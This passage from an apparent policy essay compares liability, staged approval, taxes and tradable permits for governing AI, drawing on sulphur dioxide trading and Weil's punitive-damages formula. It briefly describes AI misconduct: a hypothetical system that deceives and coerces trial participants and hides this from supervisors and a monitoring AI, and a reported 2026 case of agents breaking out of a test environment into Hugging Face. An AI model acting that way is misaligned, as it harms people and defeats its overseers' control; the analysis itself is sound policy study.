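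Finally, liability and regulation both cost money to run. Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the expense of operating the courts as the administrative cost of liability. Most of these costs arise only after someone has been harmed, while a safety agency has to inspect companies every year. Administrative costs therefore favour liability for the many thousands of businesses that use AI in ordinary products, because inspecting them all would be expensive. They favour regulation for frontier developers, because there are few of them to inspect and a single widespread failure could lead to a very large number of lawsuits.

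These considerations favour liability when an AI product injures an identifiable customer in a way the developer could have foreseen, and safety rules when the harm could be catastrophic or hard to trace. Shavell finds a similar division in existing law, where ordinary accidents mostly lead to lawsuits while hazards to health and the environment are heavily regulated.

The case for liability depends on companies judging their own risks correctly. If their mistakes were random, some would take too much care and others too little. But people who build a technology may be systematically too confident in it.

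### When developers are more optimistic than the public

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines how charges work when a developer expects less harm to outsiders than the rest of society does. In the model, the developer can sell an AI system to a limited group of users, learn something about its dangers, and then decide whether to release it to everyone or withdraw it. No argument changes the developer's expectations before this test.

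Suppose the public authorities expect a full release to do $100 million of harm to other people, while the developer expects $20 million. The developer would earn $50 million from the release. If it has to pay for the harm afterwards, it expects to pay $20 million and goes ahead, although the authorities would prefer that it didn't. Payment after harm leads to the right decision when everyone agrees about the risk, but it fails here because the developer multiplies the penalty by its own estimate of the risk. A developer that is certain its system is harmless won't be deterred by even an enormous penalty.

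A charge in advance avoids this problem because the authorities set it from their own estimate. The developer, facing a $100 million bill, does not release the system. Guerreiro and colleagues adjust the charge slightly for the harm the developer itself would suffer, but it broadly works for the decision on full release.

A charge works less well for testing. Testing a risky system on real users does some harm immediately but provides information that may allow a profitable release later. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the later release more and is willing to pay the charge on more test users than society would want.

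How much larger the test becomes depends on how quickly extra users improve the chance of learning something. In the model, that chance rises with the number of test users raised to a power α, until learning is certain. The best test size is proportional to the ratio of expected later gains to immediate costs, raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If α is 0.5 and the developer thinks this ratio is twice as high as the authorities do, it will want a test four times as large as the authorities want.

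The authorities cannot observe how optimistic a developer is, so they cannot reliably base a surcharge on it. If pessimists paid less, every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic. With a charge per user, the best the authorities can do is set one rate for all developers, which will usually leave some tests too large or too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough to release immediately or needs a test, and if it needs a test, limits the number of users. After seeing the results, the regulator either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't have to find out what the developer believes, because in the model every developer wants a test at least as large as the limit and so runs one of exactly that size.

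Two-stage approval also works when a developer cannot pay for large harms, because its limits on the number of users do not depend on what the developer can pay. Guerreiro and colleagues model this case by capping charges at the developer's sales revenue. Under that cap, charging the developer after harm occurs fails even if everyone agrees about the risk, and charging in advance still leads to tests of the wrong size.

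Regulators have used staged approval before. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try new products on a limited group of customers under supervision, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. Self-driving cars have gone through similar pilot schemes, in restricted areas and conditions. However, financial products and cars are easier to confine to a test than software that anyone can copy.

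The result depends on treating the regulator's estimate of the risk as correct. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, two-stage approval will keep a useful product off the market. Payment after harm would then be better, because the developer would release the product and pay little. A limit on the size of a test also cannot help when an overly cautious developer wants to test less than society would like.

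The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results and that the regulator can reverse a release. A developer that controls the test may not report everything it finds, and nobody can recall an AI system's weights once other people have downloaded them. If either assumption fails, the regulator has to be stricter at the first stage, because it can no longer rely on correcting its mistakes at the second.

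Guerreiro and colleagues find that a charge can work as well as approval if it takes all the revenue of any developer that departs from the approved number of users. Such a charge is much like the prohibitive rate in Kaplow and Shavell's description of a limit, so the model is really an argument against charging a constant amount per user.

### Gradual adoption while society learns

A test on a small group may not reveal harms that take decades to appear. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology when such harms are possible. Each industry in the model uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back to the old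 one.

In this model, information about the risk comes from the passage of time. The main example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if one is, an average wait of 20 years. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and to add the others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

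Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage in each industry would be one to five times its output, and that an industry has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

The finding that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly rests on two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes it more dangerous if it goes wrong. More of its benefits also lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. The finding holds only when the damage from a disaster in an industry would exceed the value of what the new technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

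Companies left to themselves adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government can correct this by taxing use of the technology at a separate rate for each industry, equal to the expected future damage that the company would not bear. Suppose that damage would equal the industry's whole output every year, and the chance that a disaster strikes in the first year and leaves the industry stuck is 0.5% (20% × 5% × 50%). If the technology improves by 2.6% a year and future losses are discounted at 4%, the stream of damage is worth about 71 times one year's output. Multiplying that by the 0.5% chance gives a starting tax of about 36% of output.

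If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the stream is worth 500 times one year's output and the tax should start at 250% of output. No company would pay that, so the tax would work as a ban. After 20 years without a disaster, the tax would still be about 105%, compared with 15% for the slower technology. The government would have to keep revising the rate as the technology improved and the danger became clearer.

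Industry-by-industry taxes also require a lot of information. A single rate for all industries is simpler, but it can only delay adoption, not change which industries adopt first. That matters when the companies that would do the most harm would bear the least of it themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax would hold back industries that bear more of the damage they cause, while the platform went ahead.

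This is why they would keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries at first. They call this a regulatory sandbox too, though it restricts whole industries until a set date rather than limiting the number of people in a test. In the model, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving companies alone, and adding a uniform tax improves it further. The government has to know which industries could do the most harm, but it doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm from each.

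The case for waiting depends on society learning at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. That seems reasonable for misuse that specialists can find in a laboratory, but less so for AI's effects on schools or politics, which may appear only when millions of people use it. If society learns mainly through use, it learns little by waiting, and it should try the technology early in a few places where it can still reverse the decision. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2024 that learning through use may even justify faster adoption, as long as adoption remains reversible.

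Irreversibility matters just as much. If every industry could return to the old technology at once after a disaster, the best policy in the model would be to adopt the new one as soon as it was more productive. Better ways of preventing misuse would also justify faster adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting risk at 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress that all the inputs are uncertain. Their model also only works if the technology improves more slowly than the 4% rate at which they discount the future. As its growth approaches that rate, the recommended level of adoption falls towards zero.

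## Taxes and tradable permits

Knowing the right charge is enough to set a tax in an economic model, but real officials also have to choose what to tax, measure it, decide who pays and watch how companies respond. A tradable permit, which gives its holder a right to a fixed amount of a limited activity and can be sold, requires similar choices. Governments have used both tools for decades to control pollution, much of which comes out of chimneys that instruments can monitor.

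### A tax on two power plants

Suppose two coal-fired power plants each emit 3,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and each ton does $300 of harm to people downwind. Officials start by choosing the tax base, the thing they will tax. Coal would be easy to measure, but under a coal tax a plant would pay the same whether its coal was high or low in sulphur, and it would save nothing by installing a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from chimney gas. Taxing sulphur dioxide rewards every way of reducing it, as long as each chimney has a reliable meter. Faivre and Cen add that taxpayers must be able to reduce the tax base, since otherwise the tax cannot change what they do.

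The officials then set the rate at $300 a ton, equal to the harm each ton causes. The law also has to specify who owes the tax and who sends it in. These may be different people, as with sales tax, which the shopper owes but the shop sends to the government. Here each plant does both, using its meter readings.

The first plant can remove up to 2,000 tons at $100 a ton, so it removes all 2,000 and pays tax on the remaining 1,000. The second would spend $500 a ton, so it removes nothing and pays tax on all 3,000. Total emissions fall from 6,000 tons to 4,000, at a cleaning cost of $200,000. Ordering each plant to remove 1,000 tons would reduce emissions by the same amount but cost $600,000. The second plant is right not to clean, because it would spend $500 to prevent $300 of harm for each ton removed.

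The tax raises $1.2 million, and none of it goes to the people downwind unless the law requires it. The second plant may also raise its electricity prices. Faivre and Cen point out that higher prices are partly how a corrective tax works, because customers then buy less of the harmful product, though critics often object when customers bear a tax.

### The same cut with permits

The government could instead issue 4,000 one-ton permits, give 2,000 to each plant, and require each to hand in a permit for every ton it emits. The first plant removes 2,000 tons, emits 1,000 and has 1,000 permits to spare. The second needs 1,000 more permits than it was given. It will pay up to $500 for each, and the first will accept anything over $100.

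If they settle on $300, the first plant spends $200,000 on cleaning and earns $300,000 from selling permits. The second spends $300,000 on permits instead of $500,000 on cleaning. Each is $200,000 better off than if the government had ordered it to remove 1,000 tons, and officials don't have to find out which plant can clean more cheaply.

Plants would do the same cleaning if the government auctioned the permits instead of giving them away, because a plant that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. But an auction at $300 a permit would raise $1.2 million for the government, as much as the tax. The main difference from a tax is that a cap fixes total pollution and leaves the price uncertain, a trade-off Weitzman analysed.

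### The sulphur dioxide programme

The best-known test of tradable permits is the American programme against acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, trace much of the problem to rules from the 1970s that limited the concentration of pollutants in local air. Utilities responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which cleared the local air by sending the gases higher, but the pollution came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

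The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 limited total emissions instead. The programme covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units from 1995, and about 3,200 units from 2000, nearly all the fossil-fuel plants in the mainland United States. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins date that cap to 2000, while the Environmental Protection Agency's *Progress Report* (2022) dates it to 2010.

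The government gave nearly all the permits, called allowances, to existing plants for free, which helped win political support. It held back 2.8% for a yearly auction, which EPA (2026) describes as a way to show the market price and supply new utilities. Anyone may bid, including environmental groups. Plants monitored their emissions continuously and owed $2,000 for each ton they emitted without an allowance. Almost all complied. Plants could save allowances for later years, so many reduced emissions early.

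Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions met the target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million in 2010. By 2023 they were 96% below the 1990 level, according to EPA. But allowances had been almost worthless for more than a decade, so the later decline had other causes.

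Cheaper rail freight also caused part of the early decline. After Congress deregulated the railways in 1976 and 1980, the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern plants fell by more than half. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to cheaper rail and the rest to the programme. Just over half of the first 263 units complied mainly by burning low-sulphur coal, and they produced 59% of the reductions. The 10% that installed scrubbers produced another 28%.

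### How much trading saved

Estimates of the savings depend on the alternative policy used for comparison. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimated savings ranging from 15% to 90% of what more prescriptive rules would have cost. Later studies found smaller savings. *An Ex Post Evaluation of the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Chan, 2014) put them at $265 million to $380 million a year in 1995 dollars. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues) found a saving of $200 million for 2002 compared with a uniform standard that would have produced the same total emissions.

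Cheap rail transport probably explains much of the difference. Trading saves money only when some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others, and plants' costs became more alike once most could afford low-sulphur coal. This makes the lower figures more convincing, but they depend on comparing the programme with a flexible standard rather than a rule requiring scrubbers everywhere, which would have prevented plants from switching to low-sulphur coal instead.

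The programme's benefits were far larger than its savings. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimated benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which hardly anyone had anticipated in 1990. Lakes and forests, which the law was originally meant to protect, recovered more slowly than scientists had expected.

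Most of the harm was to people's lungs, so it mattered where each ton was emitted, but plants everywhere needed the same number of allowances per ton. Chan and colleagues found that in 2002 plants in the western United States transferred allowances to plants in the east, where more people were exposed. Health damage was $2.1 billion higher than it would have been without trading, though still $170 million lower than under the uniform standard. As a remedy, Schmalensee and Stavins mention setting exchange rates between places so that a plant near a large city needs more allowances for each ton.

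### How the market ended

By the late 1990s the health evidence justified a much lower cap, but EPA had no power under the 1990 law to change it. In 2005 the agency used another part of the Clean Air Act to require plants in many eastern states to hand in three allowances per ton instead of one. Companies could save existing allowances for the new scheme, so prices rose sharply, briefly passing $1,200.

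North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that interfere with air quality in other states, and unlimited trading between states could not guarantee that. A federal appeals court struck down the new rule in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. EPA completed a replacement in 2011 that gave each state its own limit and allowed little trading across state lines. Plants had to meet the state limits no matter how many federal allowances they held, so they had almost no reason to buy more.

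The table gives the price per ton at EPA's yearly auction of allowances for immediate use. The figures come from Schmalensee and Stavins and from EPA records, including *1996 SO2 Allowance Auction*, *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* and *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026).

| Auction | Price per ton |
|---|---|
| 1996 | $66.05 |
| 2004 | $273 |
| 2005 | $703 |
| 2008 | $390 |
| 2009 | $70 |
| 2011 | $2.00 |
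| 2012 | $0.56 |
| 2026 | no bids |

Pollution did not return when the market collapsed, because stricter rules had taken over. But the collapse hurt companies that had cut their emissions early and saved the allowances, and it gave investors a reason to distrust the next market a government creates. That distrust matters most for investments that take years to pay off, such as research.

### Whether prices change what people invent

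Once a plant meets a fixed standard, it gains nothing from a better scrubber unless it also pays for every ton it emits. Economists therefore expect charges to encourage invention, and two studies from 2016 used patents to test this.

Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre studied the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005 and requires power plants and factories to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The market covers individual sites above a certain size, so a company with one large boiler may be covered while a similar company with several small ones is not. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched covered companies with similar uncovered ones and compared how their patenting changed after the market opened. They estimated that the market increased covered companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting.

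Covered companies file only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the increase amounted to less than 1% of the European total. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that the market affected other companies' patenting. But the price of a permit fell almost to zero in 2007, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of a high and steady price.

Fuel prices had a larger effect on car makers. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors sorted the industry's patents into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Fuel prices vary between countries, largely because of tax, and car makers depend on different countries for their sales. The researchers calculated an average fuel price for each company, weighted by the importance of each market to the company, which they estimated from its earlier patent filings. When that price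 was 10% higher, the company filed about 10% more clean patents and roughly 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with many dirty patents also tended to keep filing them, which is a reason to introduce a charge early.

Rules can also lead to inventions, though perhaps different ones. The economist David Popp found in 2003 that inventors filed more scrubber patents before the 1990 law, when rules required new coal plants to install scrubbers, than after it. The earlier inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run, but only the later ones made them better at removing sulphur dioxide, which the permit market rewarded.

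These studies count patents, a rough measure of useful invention, but together they suggest that inventors look for ways to reduce whatever a company has to pay for. This helps when the company pays for the harm itself, as it does with sulphur dioxide. If it pays for something only loosely related to the harm, inventors may find ways to lower the bill without reducing the harm.

### What AI taxes are for

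Faivre and Cen write that an AI tax can discourage a harmful activity, share out AI's costs and gains, or pay for oversight. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall as close to the harmful activity as possible, while a tax on profits or revenue suits the other two purposes better.

Ohio has a charge of the first kind, though it is an electricity tariff rather than a tax. Utilities build power lines and plants to meet the demand that data centres forecast, and if that demand doesn't appear, households may have to share the cost. Ohio's regulator therefore requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A data centre can lower its bill by forecasting its demand more realistically, as the regulator wants.

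Few AI tax proposals match the harm so closely. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, and 14 others, including taxes on chips, data, automation and wealth. Some target a particular harm, such as a water fee for data centres or a tax on surveillance data. None of the 34 headings describes a charge on accident risk or dangerous capabilities.

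Ramzanali sees taxes mainly as a way to protect government revenue, discourage layoffs and limit the power of large companies. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government would lose money if AI replaced many workers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax could achieve all three aims without making any model less likely to help someone build a weapon.

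A tax that only raises money can still reduce danger if the government spends it on oversight. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, up to $10 million for 2026. A 0.1% levy on $10 billion of AI revenue would raise the same amount. The American tobacco industry already pays fees that support its regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. But the law has to reserve the money for oversight, or a later Congress can easily spend it on something else.

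### The token tax bill

The most detailed recent tax proposal in Congress concerns jobs. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August, would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. A large AI company would pay a percentage of the value of the tokens it sells or a percentage of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

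A company with $1 billion in AI revenue would pay at least $30 million. It would pay more only if its tokens were worth over $1.5 billion, which might happen if it gave many away or sold them cheaply to a related company. For most companies, the token tax would therefore work as a revenue tax.

The money would pay for a new agency to create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. The computer scientist Serena Booth argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace workers. That is doubtful, since the starting rates apply even when unemployment is low, and $50 billion of AI revenue would yield $1.5 billion a year. Opponents such as Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026), say that taxing AI would slow American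 development or send it abroad.

The bill does almost nothing to make AI safer, and its sponsors don't present it as a safety measure. A developer's tax depends on its sales, so installing the safety measure in the $10 million example would not lower the tax. The developer would still be $8 million worse off for installing it.

### Paying tax in company shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax that companies developing generative AI would pay in shares. A company can issue shares even when it makes no profit, so the tax would reach companies that are losing money. It would also apply to tax-exempt organisations. Large companies issue shares routinely. The public would gain a say in how the companies are run and a claim on their future profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits arguing that the tax takes property unconstitutionally, and they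 acknowledge a risk of corruption when a government owns part of a company.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax of this kind in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half of the company. If the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the government an equal number. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists the bill as waiting in the Senate Finance Committee.

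The shares would go into a public fund, and Congress could spend about 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to citizens and services such as health care. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote aims that include public safety and worker welfare, even when this reduced profit.

In the $10 million example, government ownership alone would not make private shareholders want to install the safety measure. They would bear half of its cost and keep half of the company's $2 million saving, so they would still lose $4 million, instead of $8 million. The tax could make the company safer only through the votes and directors it gives the government. Half of the votes is usually enough to block a proposal, but not to pass one without other support.

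The bill also forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This protects competition but might prevent the commission from getting rivals to delay risky models together. Citizens' payments would also depend on the companies' share prices, so the government would have a financial reason to want them to grow. That could make it a less strict regulator.

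### Measurable but not dangerous

Tokens, computing power and revenue are attractive tax bases because companies already record them. The table compares several bases, drawing on Faivre and Cen for what each one covers.

| Tax base | What it covers | How a company can pay less without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | Customers' use of a model, but not the original training | Develop or run models in-house |
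| Computing power bought from others | Training and use | Build its own data centre |
| Data-centre electricity and water | Nearly all AI computing, and much that is not AI | Use more efficient equipment |
| Profits above a threshold | The most profitable companies | Rearrange its accounts or business units |

A tax on any of these bases applies the same rate to harmless and dangerous uses. Suppose a translation company spends $1 million a year on tokens and makes a profit of $50,000. A 10% token tax costs it $100,000, so it closes or uses less AI. A fraudster who spends $1,000 on tokens to steal $100,000 pays an extra $100 and carries on. The tax deters users who gain little from each token, and they are often not the ones who do the most harm.

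The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1973 how to set a single tax rate when some uses of a product do more harm than others. The best rate is an average of the harms, giving more weight to uses that shrink more when the price rises. Suppose a $1 tax on each batch of tokens would reduce harmless use by 90 batches and dangerous use by 10, and each dangerous batch does $10 of harm. The best rate is then $1, because (90 × $0 + 10 × $10) ÷ 100 = $1. If the tax would reduce dangerous use by only one batch, the best rate falls to about 11 cents, and even a token tax set at the best rate could prevent almost no harm.

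The tax could even increase the danger. A developer that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do either when someone downloads the model's weights and runs it privately. Casar's bill taxes downloaded models only when a company uses them to reduce its workforce costs, so a criminal running one would owe nothing. A higher token tax would give every user, including criminals, more reason to switch to models that nobody monitors. A tax on all computing power would avoid this problem, but it would make safety work more expensive, because testing a model and monitoring it with another model both take computing power.

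### Charging different rates

One answer is to lower the tax for safer models. Faivre and Cen suggest exempting companies whose systems do well on safety, fairness or privacy tests. A large enough discount would work like the subsidy in the $10 million example. Tax credits for safety research rely on a similar idea.

Differentiated rates could have helped in the sulphur dioxide market because researchers can estimate how many people live downwind of a plant. There is no comparable way to measure how dangerous an AI system is, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may learn to pass tests without reducing the underlying risk. The government also has to decide which safety measures earn a discount. A discount for one approved measure is close to a rule that companies can pay to avoid, and it loses the main advantage of a charge, which is that companies can look for better measures themselves.

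A rougher approach is to tax only the largest models. Sanders's bill counts selling an AI model as a taxable business only if training it took at least 10^25 computing operations. As a way of limiting danger, this is more defensible than a token tax, because the most capable new models usually need a lot of computing power and the tax can apply before release. But developers would have a reason to stop just below the threshold, and a specialised model for designing dangerous molecules might never reach it.

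The evidence on invention raises a more serious problem. Taxing fuel encouraged companies to develop cars that need less of it, which was the aim. Taxing computing power would encourage developers to develop ways to build equally capable models with less of it. Those models would be just as dangerous, and more people could afford to make them. Sanders's bill requires the Treasury to adjust its threshold every year as training methods improve, which would keep the tax up to date but would not stop the methods from spreading.

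Faivre and Cen accept that taxes are a poor fit for some harms. They argue that taxing discrimination or loss of privacy would imply that a certain amount is acceptable, much as the fine in Haifa made lateness seem acceptable to parents. They recommend adding taxes to other kinds of AI oversight, mainly where a company's activity is easy to measure and clearly linked to the harm.

### Permits for computing power

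Proposals for tradable computing permits are still rare. *AI Cap-and-Trade* recommends a permit market that would reward companies for using less computation. The market is meant to cut emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete, not to prevent dangerous models.

A permit market meant to reduce the danger from AI would cap the total computing power that developers could use for training. Suppose the government gives each of five developers a permit for 2 × 10^25 operations. If one developer buys the other four permits, it can train a single model with 10^26 operations, five times its original limit. Total computing power stays within the cap, but that model is probably more dangerous than any that the five could have trained separately. Similarly, sulphur dioxide trading kept total emissions under the cap but moved some of them to places where they harmed more people.

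The government could set a size threshold for training runs and either require extra permits for each operation above it or ban runs that exceed it. A ban would prevent the largest models directly, and trading would then only decide who trains the smaller ones. Trading would save little money if developers had similar costs, as power plants did once cheap coal reached them. A rich developer might also buy unneeded permits to keep rivals out.

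The cap would also need regular revision. In the sulphur dioxide programme, EPA could not lower the cap when evidence of harm grew, and its attempt to get around the law ended in court. Training methods improve much faster than scrubbers did, so a computing cap fixed by Congress in statute could be far too loose within a few years. A law that lets an agency lower the cap on a published schedule would solve part of this problem and give developers some warning of what their permits will be worth.

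## Legal liability for harm

Unlike a token tax, legal liability costs a developer money only if its models hurt someone. How much this risk changes the developer's choices depends on what victims must prove in court and how much the developer could pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

In most accident cases, American courts ask whether the defendant was negligent. The victim of an AI accident has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That usually means naming a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, which is difficult when the evidence is in the developer's files and experts disagree about what careful AI development involves. Courts don't normally accept the argument that the developer should have kept its model off the market.

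Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the model caused the harm. Courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability is a compromise that requires the victim to also prove that the product was defective. When the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful.

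The choice of liability rule can determine whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the developer in the $10 million example has installed its safety measure, but a 2% chance of the $2 billion accident remains. Releasing the model would earn $30 million before any accident losses. The expected harm is $40 million, of which $4 million would fall on the developer. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing to the other victims, so it expects to gain $26 million and releases the model. Under strict liability, it bears the whole $40 million, so it expects to lose $10 million and does not release the model. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence influences how carefully companies carry out an activity, but not how much of it they do.

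Holding back is the right decision here unless the model's users would gain more than $10 million beyond what they pay for it. Critics of strict liability worry about cases where users would gain that much. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that a government can reward AI's wider benefits more precisely by subsidising them directly than by letting developers leave some of their accident costs to other people.

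Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent precautions, because a company that invents a better safety technique pays less in damages. Negligence law mostly encourages developers to adopt established practices, since a court will not call a company careless for lacking a technique that doesn't exist yet. Weil considers this incentive to invent especially important for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

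### When the harm is larger than the company

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a safety measure would cut the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion). But the company can lose no more than $100 billion, so the measure is worth only $100 million to it. If the measure costs $500 million, the company will not install it, even under strict liability.

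The company has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller, either. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save other people $700 billion, but the disaster would still bankrupt the company.

A negligence rule can work better than strict liability here. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% without the measure and 0.9% with it, and a court would consider a company careless for leaving it out. Installing the measure then frees the company from all liability, saving it an expected $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so it is willing to spend the $500 million. This works only if the court knows that the measure existed and was worth its cost. The advantage also disappears if the court requires proof that the measure would have prevented this particular disaster, since it would have prevented only one in ten.

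### Weil's proposal

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Developers would be strictly liable, owe punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened, and have to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities.

Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, so the company would pay for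 the $2 billion risk as well as the $10 million injury.

The general formula comes from Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from disasters too large for the developer to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm from incidents the developer can pay for, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share.

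EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the risk of disaster. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all injuries the developer can pay for. When every injury is of the same kind, as in the clinical trial, EP / EA is 1 and the formula gives $2 billion × 0.01 × 1 = $20 million.

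Suppose the same system also made billing errors that cost 100 other people $100,000 each, and that EP is 1 for the deceived participants but 0.2 for the billing victims. CT is now $20 million and EA is 0.6. Each participant receives $2 billion × 0.005 × (1 / 0.6), or about $16.7 million. Each billing victim receives about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the people harmed by the deception, the behaviour that could have led to much worse harm.

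Weil suggests estimating N from safety tests of the model. For each way a catastrophe could happen, experts would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing it and the chance that it would do so if capable. If those are 10% and 2%, the combined chance is 0.2%, and a $1 trillion disaster adds $2 billion to N. Adding up the known scenarios gives a minimum for N, because experts will not think of every scenario.

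American law would have to change before a court could award such damages. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove after an AI accident. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. The constitutional limit is harder to avoid. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the awards in the clinical trial are 200 times the compensation. Judges might be more willing to accept a large award if a statute had set the formula in advance.

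Weil would prefer a statute to a court ruling, because developers respond to the damages they expect and a court can't announce its policy before it has a case. A statute could also make insurance compulsory. A developer could then release a dangerous model only after persuading an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk. This would partly deal with the overconfident developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, since somebody outside the company would also have to judge the risk. States that don't let companies insure against punitive damages, including California and New York, would have to change that rule.

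### Disasters without a warning

Weil accepts that the plan works only if smaller accidents usually come before catastrophes. If developers and their insurers are confident that no smaller accident will happen first, they have little reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

A company may expect to pay too little even when a lawsuit is fairly likely. Suppose the system in the clinical trial created a $2 billion risk but had only a 10% chance of causing an accident that led to a lawsuit. If the jury would award $2 billion, the company would expect, before release, to pay 10% of that, or $200 million. For the company to expect to pay the full $2 billion, the award would have to be $20 billion. The formula produces that award if CT is the harm that the company could have expected at release, which is $1 million (10% of $10 million). But Weil suggests that courts can estimate CT from the harm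 that the system actually did, which would be $10 million, and the award would then be only a tenth as large.

If a company creates a $2 billion risk and the chance of a warning accident is 1%, the right award would be $200 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets couldn't pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Its assets would cover the right award only if the warning accident were at least 2% likely. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available, but only up to the policy limit.

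Nobody knows how likely such warnings are. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack looks like a warning, since it showed what the agents could do but caused limited damage. An engineered pathogen that spreads widely on its first release would give no such warning.

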